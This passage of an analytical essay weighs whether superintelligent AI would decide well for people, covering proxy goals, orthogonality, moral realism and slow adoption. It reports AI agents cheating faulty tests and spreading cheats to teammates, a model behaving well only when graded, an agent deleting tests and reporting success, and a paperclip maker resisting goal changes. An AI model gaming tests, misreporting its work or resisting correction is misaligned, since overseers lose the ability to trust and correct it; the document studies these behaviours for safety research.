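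The simulations behind this hypothesis assume that thinking about the grader gives a model an advantage on average, and that the habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. Readers pointed out that thinking about the grader takes effort that might not be worthwhile, and that other skills, such as arithmetic, are also useful for many tasks. Working out what the user wants is another such skill, and varied training might favour it just as much, provided the grader rewards what users want.

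Researchers would need measurements to settle this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

### How cheating spreads among agents

A company could run a superintelligence as many copies working together, so it matters whether one copy exploiting a proxy affects the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

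In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The proxy could also lead agents to cheat when they had no example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such message.

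Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected, but agents could still learn from them how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

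However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The cheating also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Models differed greatly too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly through a group of AI agents, but not that more capable agents will inevitably cheat.

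### Discounting the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose treating high estimates with "disciplined skepticism" by using Bayesian methods to discount each one according to how unreliable it is. Suppose true values have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Plan A appears to be worth 2, with an error variance of 1, and plan B appears to be worth 3, with an error variance of 4. The discounted values are 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1 for A and 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6 for B, so A is the better choice. If all the estimates were equally unreliable, discounting wouldn't change their order, but it would still stop a government from paying 1.5 for a plan worth 1.1.

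The method requires knowing how much the true values vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, which can infer this from all the estimates together. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1.

Discounting is a good remedy for the optimizer's curse, but somebody still has to know how large the errors are. A shop can find out by comparing its sales forecasts with its sales, and a careful analyst would see that a plan apparently worth 900 must be a mistake if no earlier plan was ever worth more than 5. But if a score omits people's well-being, and nobody measures well-being, no record of past errors will reveal the omission, so discounting works poorly when the goal is incomplete.

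### Limiting the search

A system could also stop short of maximizing its proxy. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor described a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the top 10% of options instead of taking the best-looking one. In the example with 1,000 plans, the ten or so flawed ones would make up about a tenth of the top 100. A random choice from those 100 would be worth about 1.1 on average, compared with roughly zero for the best-looking plan.

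If none of the plans were flawed, however, the best-looking one would be worth 2.3 and the random choice only 1.2, so the caution would lose almost half of the benefit. The random choice also leaves a 10% chance of picking a flawed plan, which is tolerable if the flaw makes the plan useless but not if it makes the plan catastrophic. A company may also be reluctant to accept less impressive results if its rivals search harder.

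Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a different limit, requiring the agent to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this would be difficult, because there are presumably many such attributes and nobody has a list of them.

### Changing the goal along the way

People could also keep correcting the goal as they see its effects. In the platform example, the designers should start by pursuing revenue and engagement quality because extra effort there does the most good. Once all four scores reach 5, no further trade-off helps, so the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent can steadily improve outcomes if people keep changing its goal to whatever currently matters most.

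Their proof requires the agent to avoid wasting resources, to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and to let people change its goal. If it could do unlimited damage between corrections, the safest choice would be to turn it off immediately. A system that thinks thousands of times faster than people could easily violate the speed condition unless its owners made it wait. People would also have to notice that well-being was falling, even though they left well-being out of the original goal because it was hard to measure.

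Reward-seeking makes corrections less reliable. Højmark and colleagues warn that when developers train a reward-seeking model to stop misbehaving, it may learn only that the grader penalises that behaviour in that setting. It could then behave well when it expects to be graded and differently elsewhere.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model's behaviour on tests unlike its training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Better scores on such tests could mean that the training worked, but they could also mean that the model had become better at guessing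 what graders like.

### Relying on the system to understand

Supporters of superintelligence often reply that a really intelligent system would know what its designers meant. This is plausible, and it fits what Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported the faulty test instead of exploiting it. A system that knew a lot about people would also be more likely to notice that a goal left out their well-being.

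But several of the recent failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding. Vaid gave every agent an explicit rule against cheating, and many broke it. The late version of o3 often described in its written reasoning a choice between keeping its promise and doing the task. Understanding an intention may not motivate a system to follow it.

Understanding what people want is also of limited use when they haven't decided. A capable system could easily work out that a health ministry doesn't want patients waiting in ambulances. But if the ministry has never decided how much longer the average journey to hospital can get for the sake of one remote village, the system can't find the answer by working out what the ministry meant.

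## Whether greater intelligence brings wisdom or good aims

A health ministry that can't decide how much to lengthen the average journey for the sake of one remote village needs judgement more than calculation. Some supporters of superintelligence expect the machine to supply judgement too, because they think a sufficiently intelligent system would also be wise and want what is good. If they are right, step 3 needs no separate defence, because the system's own standard would already be good.

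### Intelligence and rationality

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence. Rationality is different from this, and Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, divide it into instrumental rationality (acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs) and epistemic rationality (holding beliefs that fit the evidence). Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for thinking and behaving irrationally despite adequate intelligence (*Rational and Irrational Thought*, Scientific American).

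A well-known question shows how this can happen. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The right answer is 5p. Many students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got it wrong, presumably because they didn't stop to check.

Other mistakes come from missing knowledge. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a virus, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. People most often say that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the virus. The correct answer is about 2%, because for every infected person who tests positive, about 50 healthy people do too.

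For many reasoning tasks, Stanovich and West report correlations with intelligence of roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, someone of above-average intelligence has only a 56% to 61% chance of being above average at such a task. Among university students, intelligence was almost unrelated to myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. Stanovich told Big Think that intelligence also gave no protection from the bias blind spot, the belief that other people are biased but you aren't.

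However, Stanovich and West's own later data weaken their case. With Maggie Toplak, they combined 20 kinds of task into a single test of rationality. In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, Ritchie (2017) points out that scores on this test correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short set of IQ-type tests. At that level, someone of above-average intelligence has about a three in four chance of being above average in rationality. PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* describes research by Bates that also counts rational thinking as part of general mental ability.

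The higher figure is probably the better guide to rationality as a whole, since a score on one task depends a lot on chance and 20 tasks average much of that out. The dispute is also partly about definitions. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) count habits such as gathering information before making up one's mind as part of rationality but not of intelligence. In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron counts them as part of intelligence. Myside bias remains an exception under either definition. Stanovich and Toplak found that people who scored highly on a questionnaire about open-mindedness were no better at avoiding it.

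This evidence gives step 2 some support, although it comes from people. An AI system that has learned statistics and can easily check every answer should rarely make the mistakes about the bat or the virus. But instrumental rationality takes the chooser's goals as given. A burglar who picks the right house, the right night and the right tools is being rational in this sense, so even a perfectly rational machine might have terrible goals.

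### Wisdom

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't settle. In some of these problems, the values at stake can't be put on a single scale. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the decision will change what the person wants. Someone deciding whether to have children faces all of these difficulties, and faster calculation wouldn't remove them.

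Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. They call the strategies she uses on the medical problem itself object-level strategies, which include rules of thumb, analysis, and stories about what is causing what. Rules of thumb can do better than a complicated analysis when data are scarce, because they use only the most important information. But Daphne knows two sensible rules that conflict here, to trust her own judgement and to trust people who know more.

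To choose between them, she needs strategies for managing the object-level ones. These are called metacognitive strategies, because metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms, asks for her colleague's view, considers whether his knowledge applies to this patient, and defers to him. Other metacognitive strategies include looking for missing facts and checking that a conclusion isn't absurd before acting on it.

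Johnson and colleagues think AI lags mainly in metacognition. They describe models that invented answers instead of admitting ignorance, and that misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They attribute this partly to training, which usually rewards a model's output and not the reasoning behind it, so an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They also attribute it to the way language models generate text, one small piece at a time from what came before, without an explicit plan. Researchers have found some planning, however, such as choosing a rhyme in advance.

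Johnson and colleagues last revised their paper in May 2025, and companies have since replaced the models it describes, but the weakness has not disappeared. In the TasteVal tests of research skill, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance, which is the kind of self-checking that Johnson and colleagues have in mind.

Even a system with excellent metacognition might have bad aims. Johnson and colleagues also describe Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have gone wrong. His method would work just as well for a candidate who planned to cancel the next election. Some psychologists define wisdom to include concern for the common good, so a system with bad aims would not count as wise. Johnson and colleagues report that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good,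 and they hope that AI would be similar. But this evidence comes from people, who have other reasons to use the skill well: they feel guilt and shame, and they have to live with their neighbours. A machine might have the skill without those reasons.

### Accepting a goal or questioning it

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, distinguishes intelligence, which accepts a goal and pursues it, from wisdom, which asks whether anyone should pursue it at all. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clean up a software project, and the agent deletes the tests and reports success. The project looks tidier, but programmers can no longer use those tests to find faults. Chang wants AI systems to settle, before they act, how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be permanent.

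Chang considers the objection that a truly intelligent system would ask these questions anyway, because the answers affect whether it can reach its goal. One of his replies is that pursuing a fixed goal more effectively never gives a system a reason to question it. Another is that certain faults, such as telling users what they want to hear, have persisted as models have become much more capable.

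The objection is partly right, because a system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would plan far ahead and avoid permanent mistakes, such as using its last iron on a factory that didn't work. But it would measure every loss in paperclips, so it would protect people only while they were useful to it, and more intelligence would only help it notice sooner when they stopped being useful. Intelligence alone doesn't seem to help a system decide whose interests to count for their own sake.

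Chang concludes that developers have to build wisdom into a system and can't expect it to emerge. He proposes a separate layer of software that would revise or reject a goal before the rest of the system pursued it. People could change the layer's rules. He has not yet published formulas or experiments, so nobody knows whether it would work. He also accepts that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is blurred.

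### The argument for expecting good aims

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Some moral questions have correct answers that people or machines can find by reasoning and weighing evidence.
2. A superintelligence would find more of these answers than people have.
3. It would act on what it found.

In his 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom accepts the first two premises with a qualification. He writes that a superintelligence would do ethics better than people "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Ethics clearly is cognitive to some extent, because many moral disagreements depend on facts. Whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive depends partly on whether lobsters feel pain, which a better scientist might find out. Science might never settle other disagreements, such as how to weigh deaths at different ages.

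Bostrom also suggests a way to use a superintelligence that doesn't depend on moral truth. People unsure how to judge an outcome could ask it what they would have concluded after thinking for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. The health ministry could ask this about the remote village. But it would get a prediction about its own officials, and different officials might have reached different conclusions. Nobody could check the prediction, since no official will ever do that much thinking.

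But Bostrom does not assume that a superintelligence would act on its moral knowledge. In the same essay, he says that choosing its initial aims well is "of the utmost importance". He expects a friendly system to stay friendly, just as a true friend wouldn't choose to become someone who wanted to hurt you. By the same reasoning, a system with bad aims would keep them. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal.

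In the experiments on cheating among AI agents, many agents broke a rule that their instructions stated plainly, which gives some reason to doubt the third premise. This is weak evidence, since an agent can know a rule without judging that it would be wrong to break it. But a system that can ignore a rule it was given might also ignore a moral truth it has worked out.

### The orthogonality thesis

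*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the best-known case against the optimistic argument. Its orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake, as perpendicular axes of a graph. The thesis holds that "more or less any final goal" could in principle go with "more or less any level of intelligence". A superintelligent system might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to calculate more digits of pi.

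The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system strongly motivated to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think it requires more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be extremely good at planning, including scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom can therefore agree that making paperclips forever is an absurd goal and still hold that a superintelligent system could pursue it.

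Bostrom's thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know that killing people is wrong and be unmoved. But the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves. A strong enough desire might override those beliefs, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. The system might also be so unlike a person that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

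In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both in theory, such as AIXI, and as physically possible machines.

Neither version shows how likely a bad goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people often defend the claim that hostile AI is possible and then argue as if they had shown it to be likely. Supporters of superintelligence can accept the thesis and still expect good aims, for instance because companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful. That argument is sensible, but it relies on how developers train the system rather than on how intelligent the system becomes.

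### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who warn about superintelligence misuse the word "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the standard argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, and that superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's existence.

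Müller and Cannon accept both premises on a charitable reading, but argue that this requires "intelligence" to mean something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find ways to reach a goal that comes from elsewhere. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

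Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the system can do what people can do, including reflect on its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might one day wonder what the point was, and they see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would be dangerous enough if both premises concern instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could consider these things wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go is important.

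They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and a general, who keeps deciding which battles are important. But their general gives up a battle to win the war. She is replacing a smaller goal with a larger one she already had, and nothing in the example leads her to ask whether the war is just. A paperclip maker could reason the same way, closing a factory this year to build a better one next year without doubting that paperclips were worth making.

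Supporters of the argument could also try to rescue it by saying that no goal is really better than any other, or that a system might see what is right and have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon answer that either assumption would need its own defence. They admit that they could be wrong, and that powerful instrumental AI could do very serious damage even if it never became a general superintelligence.

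### Whether a system would change its own goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on goals, that wouldn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether protecting ecosystems was a better goal. But it would need a standard for comparing the two, and while it was deciding, its only standard would be the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal would nearly always produce more of them, so it would keep that goal.

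An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would change that goal in unusual cases. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the more powerful AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because refusing would leave fewer paperclips. Bostrom gives a more ordinary reason for a system to change its goals. If others can inspect its goals, a system might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals. The system does not discover in either case that its old goal was wrong.

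Müller and Cannon object that the imagined Go machine can apparently think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not that killing all humans is bad. Häggström answers that it can consider both thoughts, but that intelligence also means not believing false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing everyone is bad when doing so would leave the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the machine might well agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it never cared about suffering.

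This is a good reply for a machine with one clear and stable final goal. Häggström admits that it is partly circular, because whether such goals are possible is part of the dispute. People rarely have a single final goal, and Bostrom accepted in a 2003 essay that the reasoning may not apply to minds with many competing desires. Today's models may be more like people in this respect, because developers shape their behaviour through training rather than writing a final goal into them. Their aims might therefore change more easily than a paperclip maker's, but the change could be for the worse as well as the better.

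### What moral realism would add

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, there are moral truths for a superintelligence to discover, which supports the first premise of the optimistic argument. Häggström points out that the argument also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and that any such agent will act on it once it does. He calls all three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each of them. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the combination only 12.5%.

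Philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowing what is right must motivate someone to do it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it, and Hume disagreed. Everyday life offers evidence for both sides. A man who leaves a restaurant without paying may know that it's wrong and feel uncomfortable about it, which suggests that the knowledge motivates him a little, though not enough to make him pay. A superintelligence with a slight reluctance to harm people and an enormous desire for paperclips would likewise act on the stronger desire. The argument that intelligence brings good aims therefore works only if moral knowledge outweighs every other desire.

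Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to understand those facts. Müller and Cannon's objection is strongest here, because a system that couldn't understand morality might not count as superintelligent under a definition that covers virtually every domain. But it could still be dangerous, since a machine that planned better than every government would be just as hard to stop whether or not it met the definition.

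Häggström also discusses a possibility between the two extremes, suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong. A system that kept reflecting on its goals might eventually settle on one of a limited number of possible goals, without being certain to reach the right one. Developers would then have to work out which of those goals were good for people and start the system close enough to one of them.

Even if the whole Tall Order were true, the result might be bad for people. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that true morality required only creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which probably wouldn't be human brains. Step 3, which says that the system's decisions would be better for people, could therefore be false even if the system were morally perfect.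 As a compromise, Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and devoting the rest of the universe to pleasure.

Supporters of superintelligence don't have to settle any of this. Even if moral realism is false, a system could still be very good for people, provided its developers managed to make it care about them. Häggström is sceptical of moral realism, but he slightly lowers his estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI because the Tall Order might be true. He puts that risk at around 10% within a century.

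### Whether to include wisdom in the definition

Anyone who claims that superintelligence would make decisions that are good for people has to say whether the word includes wisdom and good aims. If it does, the claim is nearly true by definition, because such a system could decide badly only if it lacked facts or time. A machine that planned better than every government, but did so in order to make paperclips, would not count as a superintelligence. But the definition gives no reason to think that anyone will build a system that meets it. A company might build the paperclip maker first, and it would be equally dangerous under any other name.

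If "superintelligence" means only an AI system that greatly outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, researchers can test for it, and recent successes in mathematics are evidence that it may be coming. The claim that such a system would make better decisions then needs a separate premise, that the system will have good aims. Evidence of good aims has to come from how developers train the system and how it behaves when nobody is grading it, because a system with other aims would score just as high on the tests.

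Either definition is reasonable, but using both in one argument is a mistake. Someone might point to AI's success at proving theorems as a sign that superintelligence is close, and then say that superintelligence will be good for us because anything so intelligent must be wise. The proofs are evidence of ability, not of the wisdom that the conclusion depends on. Müller and Cannon accuse pessimists of the same mistake, switching between two meanings of "intelligence".

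A company that wanted its system to count as superintelligent in the fuller sense would have to test it for wisdom. Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI systems detailed social dilemmas and having people score the reasoning as well as the answer. They also ask how people could recognize a machine wiser than themselves. For example, a judge who had never thought of consulting a junior colleague might mark someone down for doing it. They conclude that no test can replace watching how a system behaves in the world, so people should introduce such systems slowly.

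## From better decisions to benefits for people

A wise system with good aims would help nobody if people ignored its advice. Step 4 of the argument for superintelligence is that people would adopt the system's decisions, and that the gains would outweigh the costs and risks of building it. People might be slow to adopt good decisions, or adopt so many that they lost control of their own affairs. They would also have to survive the system's development to benefit from it.

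### What intelligence needs to work with

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discusses the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. Extra intelligence may help little if something else is missing, just as more pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He doesn't think it would transform the world within days, but he also doesn't think it would add very little.

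Amodei argues that slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, the laws of physics and people would all hold superintelligent AI back. A well-behaved AI system wouldn't break laws or harm anyone, so it would have to wait for clinical trials, new laws and changes in people's habits. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, he writes, but regulations or misplaced fears have greatly reduced their impact.

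He is less confident about goals that depend more on people. He thinks having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, but he is less sure that AI could end poverty, because corruption and weak institutions stand in the way. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, half from economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. When he wrote, output in sub-Saharan Africa was about $2,000 a person. Leaving aside population growth, ten years at 20% would raise that to about $12,400, roughly China's level. If finance ministers ignored the economic advice and only the technology spread, ten years at 10% would raise it to about $5,200, so most of the gain would depend on them following the advice.

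A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can confidently rule out AI speeding up or getting around most of these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to get around many of them over time. For example, malaria is hard to eradicate because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that worked after one dose would need much less cooperation from patients. A gene drive, which spreads an altered gene through wild mosquitoes until they die out, might need only a few releases. But it would affect everyone in the region, including people who objected, so they would all still deserve a say even though fewer of them would have to cooperate.

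### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and institutions to slow AI down much more than Amodei expects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and predict that it will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, persuading people to use the products, and reorganising firms and laws around them. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the other stages.

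Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners found that electrification alone didn't make their factories much more efficient. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to learn how to do this by experiment in each industry.

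Slow adoption can also protect people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. A hospital that waited for independent tests would have made a better decision than one that bought the software at once.

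In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI can't remove external limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

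The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. People have been quick to try AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but because most used it rarely, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In another survey, most doctors said they used AI, but many meant tasks such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old, and the models have become much more capable since.

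More recent evidence also shows a gap between use and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI for at least one kind of work. Among organisations using AI, the share using it at scale had risen from 38% to 44% in a year. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it made them more productive and about half said it helped them make better decisions.

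People may overrate their own decisions, or AI may be improving mostly small ones. Profit is also an imperfect measure of benefit. If every supermarket used AI to waste less food, competition might force them all to cut prices, and shoppers would gain while profits stayed the same. Still, the survey fits the history of electricity. About 6% of respondents reported a large effect on profit, and their organisations tended to redesign work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. (Well-run organisations may simply be better at both redesigning work and making money.)

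### Missing solutions and missing agreement

Disagreement can prevent a benefit altogether, rather than just delay it as slow adoption does. In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, De Villiers-Botha worries that a superintelligent system's climate plan might come too late. She also points out that climate change and poverty are hard to solve partly because many people and organisations would have to stop acting in their own short-term interest.

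Suppose ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 6, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 6 = 4. But each country pays 6 for a cut worth only 1 to itself, so it would be 5 better off not cutting, whatever the others do. The countries already know the best joint plan, yet none has a reason to carry out its part. An excellent AI adviser that served only one government would advise it not to cut.

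AI could help by making the cut cheaper. At a cost of 3, each country would still lose by acting alone, but a joint agreement would now be worth 7 to each. At any cost below 1, each country would gain by cutting alone, so they wouldn't need an agreement. Amodei expects AI-assisted research to make action on climate change so much cheaper that many objections no longer matter. AI could also help design a treaty, for example one with a penalty of more than 5 for any country that failed to cut. But the countries would have to accept the penalty, and someone would have to collect it.

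The promised benefits of superintelligence therefore differ in how much of the work a better problem solver could do:

| Problem | What is missing | What AI could add | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | A cure | The cure | Test it, pay for it and agree to take it |
| Polio | Mostly access and trust, since vaccines exist | Better-planned vaccination campaigns | Let vaccinators in and accept the vaccine |
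| Climate change | Agreement on who pays, and cheaper technology for some uses | Cheaper technology and better ways to check emissions | Share the cost and replace old equipment |
| Poverty | Money, knowledge and honest institutions, in different mixtures | Better economic advice and cheaper goods | Reduce corruption and share the gains |

Amodei observes that most people eventually adopt new health and consumer technologies, and that those whose adoption stalls, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. A cure for Alzheimer's disease is therefore a much better example for supporters of superintelligence than a solution to climate change.

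De Villiers-Botha also says a solution would have to be morally acceptable to everyone, and suspects none may exist. That standard is too strict, because hardly any law is acceptable to everyone. Governments still enforce laws against people who voted the other way, but they need some right to do so, and it isn't obvious that good advice from a machine would give them that right.

### Knowing best and being in charge

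Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon knows more than the patient, but is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has consented. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority has to come from somewhere else.

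Estlund's reason is that people may not accept the supposed experts as experts. If one religion were true, its followers would know best about many questions, but this wouldn't entitle them to rule over everyone who honestly doubted it. Estlund dismisses some objections, such as an objection to equal rights from someone who wants to dominate another race. But he thinks the case for obeying a ruler has to be acceptable from every remaining point of view.

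He thinks democracy can pass this test. Reasonable people can agree that public discussion and voting produce better decisions than tossing a coin, even if some expert would do better. He compares democracy with trial by jury. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, since trials are a fairly reliable way to find the guilty.

Estlund concedes in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a majority also orders people about, and adds that some bosses can be legitimate. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right in order to prove it.

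Caplan's reply would be stronger for a superintelligence than for a panel of economists, because the machine might know best and be able to show it. If it had predicted floods correctly for thirty years, few reasonable people could deny its skill, and a city would be foolish to ignore its warnings. Its skill at setting a national budget would be much harder to show. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. A machine might acquire that expertise, but people would still need a way to recognise it, and its track record would be very short for decisions that are rarely made.

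In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher extends Estlund's worry from experts to algorithms. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape how far people can take part in them. A tax office could set up such a system by asking an algorithm to choose people to audit, letting it send out recommendations that officials could reject, or letting it run audits with no official able to intervene. Danaher warns that officials may be unable to question the algorithm even when allowed to, because it may rely on factors too complex for anyone to understand.

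Danaher judges a way of governing by both its results and how it treats people. An opaque system with excellent results is a hard case on this view, because giving it up would worsen results and keeping it would shut people out of decisions that bind them. He concludes that neither resisting such systems nor accommodating them is likely to succeed without risking other things people value.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own duties, and that algorithms don't seem to have duties in the relevant sense. Even if algorithms have no such duties, an office that uses one does. If a benefits office rejects a claim and no official can explain why, the claimant has no way to show that the office made a mistake.

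### Delegating a decision and taking it back

Supporters of superintelligence can also use Estlund's surgeon example in reply. If consent can give a doctor authority, people could consent to let a machine decide, as long as they could change their minds. Someone who lets software manage their savings already does this. A legislature could do it for a whole country, much as many legislatures have let a central bank set interest rates, and could repeal the law if things went badly. The law would bind people who had voted against it, as other laws do.

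Individuals could also refuse AI's help. Amodei fears that the people who are worst at making decisions would be most likely to refuse it, and would fall further behind everyone else. But he doesn't think it would be ethical to coerce them. He also thinks governments shouldn't hand their economic policy over to AI, even if it could do the job.

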